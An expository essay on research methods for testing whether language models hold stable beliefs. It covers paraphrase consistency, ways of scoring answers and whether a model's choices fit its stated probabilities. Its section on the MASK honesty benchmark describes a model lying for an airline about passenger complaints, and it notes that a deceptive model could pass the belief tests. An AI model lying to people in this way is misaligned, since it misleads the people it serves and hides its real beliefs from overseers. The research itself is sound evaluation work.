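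Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, were stricter, because a small change to a medical question can change the right answer. They started with 200 questions and ten rewordings of each. They kept a rewording only if at least two of three NLI models classified it and the original as implying each other, which left 1,776 of the 2,000. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these, and the clinician, who had the final say, rejected only 15 more.

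Random sampling complicates the third step, because a model may answer differently even when the wording stays the same. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this effect in models that grade answers, using κ, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Five runs with identical instructions gave a κ of 0.89 at a temperature close to zero, but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. A researcher who tested rewordings at the higher temperature could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

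Faghih and colleagues avoided this mistake by using deterministic decoding, which removes the random draws. Researchers can also collect several answers to each wording and check whether answers to different wordings disagree more than answers to the same wording do. This second method takes more computation, but it also shows how the model behaves at the settings people use.

### Four ways to compare answers

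Researchers mainly use four methods to decide whether two answers agree, and each makes characteristic mistakes.

| Method | Two answers agree if | Same content, counted as different | Different content, counted as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | They are the same string of characters | "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" | "Yes" to a question and "Yes" to a negative version of it |
| Embedding similarity | A model that turns texts into lists of numbers gives them similar lists | A one-word answer and a long sentence that says the same | "The patient has chest pain" and "The patient denies chest pain" |
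| Mutual entailment | Each follows from the other | "In 1998" and "On 1 October 1998", if only the year matters | Two answers that differ in a detail the NLI model misses |
| LLM judge | A language model says that they agree | "Canberra" and "Canberra, I think", if the judge treats hedging as a change | "Sydney" and "Melbourne", if the judge only marks answers right or wrong |

Rigid scoring can make a stable model look erratic. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. The usual automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than using a written answer. Scored this way, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template,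 with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

For a mathematics benchmark, the researchers scored answers with software that checks whether two expressions are equal. Its results were about as stable as the judge's because it matched answers that had the same content but were written differently. This suggests that automatic scoring was not itself the problem.

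Embedding similarity has the opposite problem: it can treat answers with different meanings as the same. Texts that share a topic and most of their words tend to get similar numbers, so the method is weakest when one small word reverses the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues say that it often misses negation, timing and severity, which a doctor can't safely ignore. The researcher must also choose a threshold for "similar enough", and there may be no threshold that accepts long and short versions of one answer but rejects a pair that differs only in "has" and "denies".

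Mutual entailment handles negation better, since "The patient has chest pain" does not follow from "The patient denies chest pain". In effect, it applies the possible-worlds account of content. But it can be too strict. A person with one belief could answer with either the exact date or just the year, yet the method separates these answers because the year does not imply the date.

An LLM judge can follow instructions about which differences matter, for example to ignore the exact date when the question asks only for the year. This makes it the most flexible of the four methods, but its verdicts depend on the instructions.

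### Scoring ten answers

Once the researcher knows which answers agree, the simplest score is the share of pairs that do. *n* answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and *UniArk* (2024) uses this count, following ParaRel, to define consistency:

pairwise agreement = (number of pairs that agree) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The other common score is *semantic entropy*, which comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that the model might as easily have given another. They sampled ten answers to a question, put answers that entailed each other into one group, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

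semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The result is 0 if all the answers have the same content and highest if they all differ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. This is the simpler of the two versions tested. The other also uses the probabilities the model gives to its answers, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model gets ten wordings of "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives these answers:

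| Content | Answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra." "It's Canberra." "The capital is Canberra." "Australia's capital is Canberra." "That would be Canberra." "Canberra is the capital." "The answer is Canberra." "Canberra, of course." | 8 |
| Sydney | "Sydney." | 1 |
| Melbourne | "It's Melbourne." | 1 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. No two strings are identical, so exact-match agreement is 0. The eight Canberra answers make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs with the same content. No other pair has the same content, so content agreement is 28/45, or about 0.62.

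Entropy differs in the same way. If we group the answers by string, each has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If we group them by content, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64 nats. Someone who compared only the strings could not distinguish this model from one that named ten different cities.

Other scores would give different numbers for the same answers. Alkaeed and colleagues compare each rewording only with the original question. If the original question got "Canberra", two of the nine rewordings changed the answer, which is 22%. If it got "Sydney", all nine changed it. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compare only whether the answers are correct, incorrect or missing. "Sydney" and "It's Melbourne" then agree, because both are incorrect, and agreement rises to 29/45. A model that named ten different wrong cities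 would therefore count as perfectly consistent. That may be acceptable in a test of reliability, but a test of belief has to distinguish one false belief from no settled belief.

Comparing contents is also better than comparing wordings for detecting errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy predicted which answers were wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which also counts a model's uncertainty about how to phrase an answer, averaged 0.691. They asked each question repeatedly in the same wording, so the result applies to random variation in the answers, not to rewording of the questions.

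So far the strings have differed more than the contents. The reverse happens when a chatbot surrounds its verdict with standard phrases. Suppose it answers one wording of a question about rent control like this:

"This is a complex question and reasonable people disagree, but on balance the evidence suggests that rent control does reduce the supply of housing. It is worth consulting a range of sources before forming your own view."

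When the question is worded another way, the model gives the same answer but with "does not reduce" in place of "does reduce". The two answers contradict each other, yet 37 of the 38 words in the second appear in the first in the same order. A score based on shared words or on embeddings would probably count this as near-perfect agreement. A mutual entailment test or a competent judge would count it as disagreement. Exact match would too, but only because it counts any difference as disagreement, even an added comma.

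### What the tests have found

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics. Rewording the questions usually changed a model's average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers changed far more. On one factual benchmark, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, had the same accuracy whether the researchers scored its answers to the original questions or its most common result across all the wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but accuracy stayed the same because the model gained as many correct answers as it lost.

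They also counted the questions on which at least one wording got a different result from the others. For GPT-4.1, this was 15% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, and 30% of those in SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions. The highest figure for any model was 48%. This measure is strict, and adding wordings makes it stricter. If a model erred at random on 2% of wordings and each question had nine wordings, about 17% of questions would show a difference.

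Some of the differences probably came from faulty rewordings. On GSM8K, human checkers agreed with the automatic equivalence check only 92.4% of the time. When the researchers kept only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its most common result on 2.0% of questions instead of 3.1%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. The stricter check barely changes the finding that weaker models are unstable, but it removes a good part of the small instability in the stronger ones.

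Many models got a question right in at least one wording after getting the original wrong. Faghih and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it, much as Jack knows who lives in 23-H but can't produce the name. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely with thousands of possible cities, but a model guessing the capital of Australia would choose from the three or four cities that people often mention. With nine attempts, it would probably name Canberra at least once.

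In another test, models wrote their own paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, but several also got many more wrong because they declined less often. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its incorrect answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovered knowledge, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its incorrect answers barely changed.

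In the clinical study, Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted for medicine. The questions were multiple-choice with the options in a fixed order, so comparing the chosen letters was the same as comparing contents. Depending on the model and dataset, rewording changed the chosen option 7% to 17% of the time on average. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Medical training did not reliably reduce these changes.

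Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding an abbreviation or switching between active and passive voice usually mattered less. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" are synonyms, so if a model changes its answer when one replaces the other, that is fairly good evidence that it has no settled belief about the case.

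The figures may be too high even for these small models, because the researchers compressed the models to save memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B uncompressed on one dataset, the share of questions with at least one such reversal fell from 20% to 12%. One other model improved by as much. The rest changed less, and two of them were less stable on one of the two datasets when uncompressed. The figures also don't show how much the answers of larger models would vary.

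Other researchers have drawn more reassuring conclusions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each reworded five ways. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring rather than the models.

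Their own data show that average accuracy can stay stable while answers to individual questions change with the template. They had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from the science set, where its accuracy had barely varied under the LLM judge. On 14% of those questions, the answer was correct with some templates and incorrect with others. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. A stable average is enough for choosing between models, but a belief concerns a particular proposition, so a researcher testing for one needs the results for each question.

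### The argument for comparing contents

The case for scoring contents, when the aim is to test for belief, can be set out in four steps:

1. Beliefs are individuated by content. People who believe the same proposition share a belief, whatever words they would use to express it.
2. So a test of whether a model has a stable belief should count a difference between two answers only if their contents differ.
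3. Wording and content can vary independently.
4. So a test of belief should compare the contents of answers and not their wordings.

The first premise is incomplete, because people also hold beliefs more or less strongly. "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, I think" name the same city with different confidence, and a test that puts them in one group misses the difference. It is best to score stated confidence separately. This second score should also compare meanings, since "I think", "probably" and "if I remember rightly" can all express about the same confidence.

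Alkaeed and colleagues' results support keeping the two scores separate. How often a model changed its answer was only weakly related to how much its confidence changed, so a model could keep its answer while its confidence shifted, or change its answer with about the same confidence. However, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, not by how the model worded its answer.

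Wording also matters to users. A patient may act on "Stop taking these tablets" but ignore "It may be worth stopping these tablets", so a company testing a medical chatbot should look at both wording and content. This is a reason to test how answers affect readers, but it doesn't change the argument about belief.

A more serious objection to the second premise is that sensitivity to wording is evidence about how a model produces its answers. Suppose a chatbot always names Canberra, but recites a sentence from an encyclopedia whenever the question contains the phrase "capital of Australia" and uses its own words otherwise. The answers agree in content, but the recitation suggests that the chatbot has memorized a text it uses for only one wording. Representationalists would want to know whether all the answers come from one internal state or from several separate entries, which some models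 that can answer a question in both directions seem to have.

That is a good reason to record differences in wording, but not to count them as disagreements. People also recite a fact in a fixed form at some times and put it in their own words at others, and we don't conclude that they have two beliefs. A difference in wording may help a researcher decide where to look inside the network, but it doesn't establish that there are two states that could change independently. A researcher could test for that by altering one state and seeing whether all the answers change.

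Differences in content need interpretation too. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model has no stable "semantic belief". That is often the best explanation, but a fragmented believer could also give incompatible answers, each reliably under its own conditions. Sometimes rewording changes the question. Subasic and colleagues point out that asking whether a text is "clear and easy to comprehend" may suggest a higher standard than asking whether it is "understandable", so a careful reader could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

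### Whether the judge can be trusted

The Canberra and rent control examples show that wording and content can vary independently, as the third premise says. But researchers need a method for comparing contents, and an LLM judge may be as sensitive to wording as the model under test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) proposes a benchmark for this problem, and Subasic and colleagues studied it on a large scale.

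Subasic and colleagues started with instructions that researchers give to LLM judges, such as "say whether a reply is understandable" or "grade an answer from 1 to 5". Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each, and human annotators confirmed that the rewordings described largely the same task. Five models then graded material from 12 datasets, in 825 combinations of material, task, model and wording. The answers being graded stayed the same across wordings.

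With identical instructions, κ was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it fell to 0.24 according to the researchers' summary, or to an average of 0.40 across the grading tasks in their detailed results. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80. In one test that ranked four models on answering factual questions, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth, depending on the judge's instructions.

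The size of the effect depended on the task. When judges graded whether an answer was supported by the evidence supplied, κ averaged 0.69, and when they graded the overall quality of a dialogue, it averaged 0.26. It averaged only 0.39 when they graded how much of the information in one text another text conveys, a task that closely resembles the last step of a paraphrase test. Judges gave those grades on a five-point scale, and a disagreement between a 3 and a 4 lowers κ as much as one between a 1 and a 5. A yes-or-no question about whether two short answers name the same city should be easier. Even so, a researcher who relies on one judge with one set of instructions has not shown that the contents of the answers differ.

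An imperfect judge may still be far better than comparing strings. Suppose a judge misjudges a random 5% of pairs. In the Canberra example, it would on average wrongly separate 5% of the 28 pairs that agree and wrongly join 5% of the 17 that don't. The expected score would be (0.95 × 28 + 0.05 × 17) / 45, or 0.61. The correct score is 0.62, and exact match gives 0.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. If a judge tended to treat hedged answers as different from unhedged ones, and the model hedged more when the question was polite, the researcher would wrongly conclude that politeness changes the model's beliefs. Collecting more answers would not help, because the judge would keep making the same mistake.

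Researchers can guard against this by using several judges or several sets of instructions. Faghih and colleagues used four judges for the factual questions and accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed. Hua and colleagues repeated part of their study with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and got almost the same results. Subasic and colleagues accepted a grade only if more than half of their five wordings produced it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human grades from 0.42, with the standard instructions alone, to 0.63. But for grades on a scale, about 41% of cases had no majority.

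### Stock answers

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. For example, a chatbot that always replies that it has no political opinions will score 1 on content agreement and 0 on semantic entropy, whatever it would otherwise say or do about politics. Because its answers all have the same content, comparing them does not reveal whether the chatbot would show political leanings in other settings.

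Refusals to answer affected the SimpleQA results in Faghih and colleagues' study. Llama 3.1 8B looked like one of the most stable models, with results that differed across wordings on only 4% of the questions. But in a related test on some of the same questions, it declined to answer 95% of the time. Qwen-2.5 7B had a similar score and declined 97% of the time. GPT-4.1 looked much less stable, at 30%, but it usually attempted an answer and was right far more often. Researchers can avoid rewarding refusals by reporting how often a model declines and calculating agreement only over the questions it tries to answer.

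Consistently false answers are harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not suited to errors a model has learned from its training data, since the model repeats them reliably. Such an error could be a false belief, which would explain the consistency. It could also be a memorized phrase that affects nothing else the model does. For example, a model might always call a library function safe but avoid it when writing code. More rewordings of the question would not reveal this, because the evidence is in the code the model writes.

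## Whether a model's choices fit its stated beliefs

Giving the same answer to every wording of a question is weak evidence of belief, because a belief should also guide decisions, bets and inferences. For example, a model that says a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease, and believes it, should also recommend screening when missing the disease would do serious harm, accept a bet on the disease at good odds, and expect abnormal blood results.

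Researchers can test whether a model believes a claim by asking a follow-up question whose answer should depend on that belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses this test on false claims that a model has just made. For example, a model that says garlic cures influenza, and believes it, should advise a hospital that is short of antiviral drugs to stock up on garlic. An LLM judge decides whether the second answer fits the claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. A contradiction is good evidence that the model didn't believe the claim. A fitting answer is weaker evidence of belief, because the claim is still in the context window and the model may only be staying consistent with it.

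*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models' answers respected logical entailment, and found that larger Mistral models tended to be somewhat more coherent. The researchers note that this is evidence of belief only if one accepts question-answering as a measure of belief. Tests of decisions give slightly stronger evidence. Although the models only write "Accept the bet" or "Decline the bet" and nobody pays them, a model that had merely learned to recite a probability would have no particular reason to bet in line with it.

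### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder reported a large test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, is enough to predict what the model will say and choose. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

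- *Kidney disease.* The model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey and decides whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf.* In this game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads part of the transcript of a game between language models and decides whether to vote out a particular player.
- *Survey experiments.* The model reads two versions of a social science survey, predicts which one produced higher answers to a certain question, and decides which one researchers should follow up.

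For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number from 0 to 1, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. The analysis then had three steps:

1. Use one set of cases to estimate how each of the 16 outputs depends on a hidden degree of belief, *z*, which can differ from case to case.
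2. For a new case, infer *z* from some of the outputs, such as the three judgments of likelihood.
3. Use *z* to predict the outputs held back, such as the 13 decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model did.

For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The number β measures how sharply the model's choice depends on its belief. Together, α and β set the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If β is 1 and α is 0.69, the threshold is one third, and the model would say yes 75% of the time with a belief of 0.6 and 33% of the time with a belief of 0.2. If β is 4 and α is 2.77, the threshold is still one third, but those rates would be 99% and 6%.

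Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so the model must become more likely to choose an option as it becomes more confident in the event that favors it. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behavior, and good predictions would not be evidence about belief. They also tried more flexible versions of the formula, including one with two hidden numbers per case, but these predicted no better.

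They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs ranked correctly, using pairs of cases where a model's outputs differed. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower.

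An attribution of belief should also work in new circumstances. To test this, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two ways of framing a decision and predicted choices in a third. They did the same with three domains. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, even when both the framing and the domain were new, but became significantly less accurate for weaker models.

Putting 16 prompts to a model every time someone wants to know what it believes is impractical, and for the best models it is unnecessary. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. In weaker models, the hidden number predicted less, and the stated probability was a worse summary of it.

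Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all of this and still deny that models have beliefs. The prompts told the model to reason before answering, so it may have worked out a similar estimate from the same patient profile 16 times without storing a belief anywhere. That would be enough for a quasi-belief but would not satisfy a representationalist. Because each prompt supplied a patient profile, a game or a survey to judge, the results mainly concern beliefs a model forms during a conversation, not standing beliefs such as one about the capital of Australia.

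### Three ways to ask for the same choice

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. The wording and the situation differ within a set, but anyone who wants the best average result should choose the same way in all three. The table shows one of the sets for the kidney patients, with a calculation of what a model with a degree of belief of 0.6 should do.

| Framing | Instruction | With a belief of 0.6 |
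|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | 0.6 is more than 0.333, so screen |
| Costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm | Not screening costs 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average and screening costs 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so screen |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8 on average, so accept |

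If a missed case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, or the bet wins *r* points or loses one, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). The other three sets used *r* = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

A model that puts the probability at 60% but declines the bet gives up 0.8 points on average, so its refusal needs explaining. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher degree of belief when the choice was presented as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest model they examined for this, and its thresholds were closest to those in the instructions.

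They do not conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs. Suppose a model screens patients whenever its degree of belief is above 0.4 but bets only above 0.7. The model isn't following the instructions, but an observer who knows its degree of belief can still predict both choices.

Risk aversion might explain why a model declines the bet, though Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility without taking a position on it. Risk aversion concerns what the model wants, so a risk-averse model could believe to degree 0.6 that the patient is ill and still decline. But its aversion would have to be strong. Since it expects to win with probability 0.6 and lose with probability 0.4, declining makes sense only if losing one point is more than one and a half times as bad as winning two points is good. If every point won has the same value, a point lost must matter more than three times as much as a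 point won.

The cost framing can help test whether a model is risk-averse. In the usual sense of risk aversion, a loss of two points is more than twice as bad as a loss of one. The larger loss in the cost framing comes from failing to screen someone who is ill, so a risk-averse model should screen even when its degree of belief is somewhat below one third. It should also require a degree of belief above one third before it bets. If a model's thresholds differed in this way in all three domains, risk aversion would be a good explanation. If only its thresholds for betting were unusual, it might weigh losses more heavily than gains, or it might have learned in training not to recommend gambling. The prompt asked whether the model would recommend the bet, and many people would hesitate to recommend a bet on a patient's illness. If the thresholds varied haphazardly, calling the model risk-averse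 would only redescribe its refusal.

### Models that bet against their own confidence

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they choose. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence in the outcome, then gave the model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favored, and the GPT models more often bet on the other side.

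Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin to check that they understood betting. If the market price implies a 25% chance of heads, the right bet is heads, because the true chance is 50%. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side.

A model that simply bets on whatever it expects to happen could pass the coin test, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier and the model can only go by the price. It could still look inconsistent on real questions, where the likelier side may be the worse bet. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market puts it at 75%, the model should bet against the event even though it expects it to happen. The market's odds are also evidence and might change the model's estimate, but moving towards the market's estimate should make its bets smaller, not reverse them.

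Pal and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different instructions about how to value money, and the directions of a model's bets in the two versions were about 90% correlated. So the bets seem to have depended on something stable, but not on the confidence the researchers had measured.

In a second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Most used it more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and measure there was none. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. Models were generally more likely to abandon answers they were less confident in, but this relationship was also moderate.

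Pal and colleagues measured models' confidence from the probabilities of answer tokens, from how often a model repeated an answer, and by asking the model. The three measures matched the models' actions to different degrees. The researchers therefore find it convincing that none of them captures the confidence a model acts on. They also think it plausible that models have no fixed confidence, and suspect that both problems contribute to the mismatch between measured confidence and actions.

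Tests of when models decline to answer have had mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence is often informative about whether they are right, but that they keep answering even when the prompt imposes a heavy penalty for errors. They would have lost much less by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then either commit the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence matched this choice better than whether the answer was correct.

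Kumaran's finding is a problem for users who want to know whether an answer is right. But we would expect it if the reports expressed beliefs, because false beliefs guide choices as much as true ones do. The two results are also compatible, since a model may commit to the answers it is most confident in and still fail to become more cautious when the penalty for errors increases.

### When a stated probability could be the belief behind a choice

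Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, work out what a model's choices would have to be like for its stated probabilities to be the beliefs it acts on. (Wilder is an author of this study as well.) They don't assume that they know what the model wants, so a model can't fail merely because it has unusual preferences, such as a dislike of risk. They set two conditions:

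- *Sufficiency.* The stated probability has to contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in choosing. Once an observer knows the stated probability, learning the choice should tell them nothing more about what the outcome will be.
- *Guidance.* As the stated probability of an event rises, the model's choices have to shift towards the options that are relatively better if the event happens.

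A model can fail the first condition even if its stated probabilities are accurate on average. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. Suppose it also diagnoses 40 of the patients with the disease, and 20 of those 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its diagnoses help distinguish the ill from the healthy, which a probability of 30% for every patient can't do. The model must have used information that the 30% figure leaves out, so that figure can't be the whole of the belief it acted on.

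Yamin and colleagues make one assumption about preferences, that they depend only on the choice and the outcome, not on the particular patient. Otherwise an observer could explain any set of diagnoses, without referring to the model's beliefs, by saying that the model wanted to diagnose exactly those patients.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition, but most of the failures were small. Adding a model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting which patients were ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others. The models did better on the guidance condition. Their choices clearly shifted as they should in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one.

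A model could meet both conditions without having the beliefs it states. Meeting them shows only that its choices are indistinguishable from those of some roughly rational agent that does have those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both conditions.

### Where the results conflict

The sufficiency failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one stated probability captures most of the information in a strong model's other answers, because the probability can still omit enough for a statistical test to detect. In both studies, the omissions are small in the strongest models.

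Smolin and Wilder's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, partly because they differ on what counts as inconsistency. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder let each prompt have its own threshold, so a model that is always too cautious about bets is still predictable. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best bet for the model's measured confidence, so they would count much of the same caution as inconsistency.

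The tasks also differ in the information they provide. A patient's profile is the same in every prompt, while answering a Metaculus question requires a model to draw on its general knowledge, and the betting prompt adds the market's odds. A model's beliefs may be steadier about a patient it has just read about than about a company's revenue in two years' time.

The two studies also differ on whether more capable models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that they are, while Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. But across Pal and colleagues' seven models, those that performed better on a task also tended to act more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. This is in line with Smolin and Wilder's result, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Consistency had a correlation of only 0.17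 with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models, which may be more consistent. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

A belief can guide a model's choices even if it is inconsistent with the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a patient being a smoker, a 50% chance to the patient having heart disease if they smoke, and a 10% chance if they don't. By the rules of probability, the overall chance of heart disease is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. If the model puts it at 35%, its beliefs are incoherent, but it could still choose treatments exactly as someone who believes the chance is 35% should.

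Yamin and colleagues ran a check of this kind. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this check. An earlier version of Pal and colleagues' paper, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, reports a related failure. After models received new evidence, the probabilities they gave could differ by up to 30% on average from those their earlier answers implied. Smolin and Wilder also cite Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), one of the papers arguing that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

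Smolin and Wilder reply that people's beliefs break these rules too, and we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. This is a fair defense of their result, because the result concerns one proposition at a time. A single number can predict 16 answers about whether a patient is ill even if the model's beliefs about smoking are inconsistent with it. But incoherence limits what an observer can predict. Someone who knew the model's degrees of belief about smokers and nonsmokers could not work out what it would say about a patient whose smoking habits were unknown.

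### Reasoning that changes the estimate

A model's stated probability and its choice can also be inconsistent because the model reasoned differently before each. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

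About half the variance among the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed, so two answers that followed the same piece tended to be more alike than two that followed different pieces. In a game of Werewolf, for instance, one piece might focus on a player's early accusation and lead to answers around 0.5, while another might focus on the player's helpful vote and lead to answers around 0.3.

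In a second experiment, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 outputs after each one. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers given after different pieces. But answers given after different pieces usually still had some predictive value for each other, so the model did not form its estimates entirely anew each time. This matters for deciding whether to attribute a belief to the model or only to one conversation.

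Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the choice in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. But the model may reach a different estimate in each conversation, and its choice could then be sensible given one estimate and still not match the other. A researcher could avoid this by branching, as Smolin and Wilder do, which means asking for the probability and the choice separately after the same piece of reasoning.

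### Deciding that a statement is a lie

Calling a statement a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes, so the honesty benchmark MASK, by Ren and colleagues, includes a procedure for identifying a model's beliefs. The researchers give a model a reason to say something false, for example by having it answer questions on behalf of a company with something to hide, and record its statement. They also ask about the same fact neutrally and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie.

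Suppose hundreds of passengers have complained about an airline, but a model acting for the airline tells a journalist that none have. By MASK's test, the model lied if it says when asked neutrally that hundreds have complained. If it still says that none have, it was honest but wrong. MASK thus measures honesty separately from accuracy. It compares what the two answers claim, not how they are worded.

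Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK assumes models have beliefs researchers can elicit, and their results give this assumption some support for the most capable models. In weaker models, whose stated probabilities are worse predictors of their choices, a neutral answer is a less reliable sign of belief. The neutral answer also comes from a separate conversation, so researchers can't use it to rule out the possibility Smith and colleagues raised, that a prompt changes what a model believes or gives it a character to play.

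To help test whether the model believed what it told the journalist, a researcher could then have it decide, in the same conversation, how much money the airline should set aside for compensation. If it sets aside enough for hundreds of passengers, it was probably relying on the information it denied. If it sets aside nothing, either it believed its statement or it is still acting the part.

### Moore's paradox

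The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it could be true. Its content contains no contradiction, since it often rains without a particular person knowing it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so anyone who asserts the first half of the sentence presents themselves as having the belief that the second half denies.

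In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested how 12 language models judge Moore's kind of sentence, in which a speaker states something and denies believing it. They built these sentences from 200 statements, attributed them to a fictional speaker called Robin, and asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. One example was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Nearly all the models ranked such sentences as people do, below an ordinary sentence ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and above a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't").

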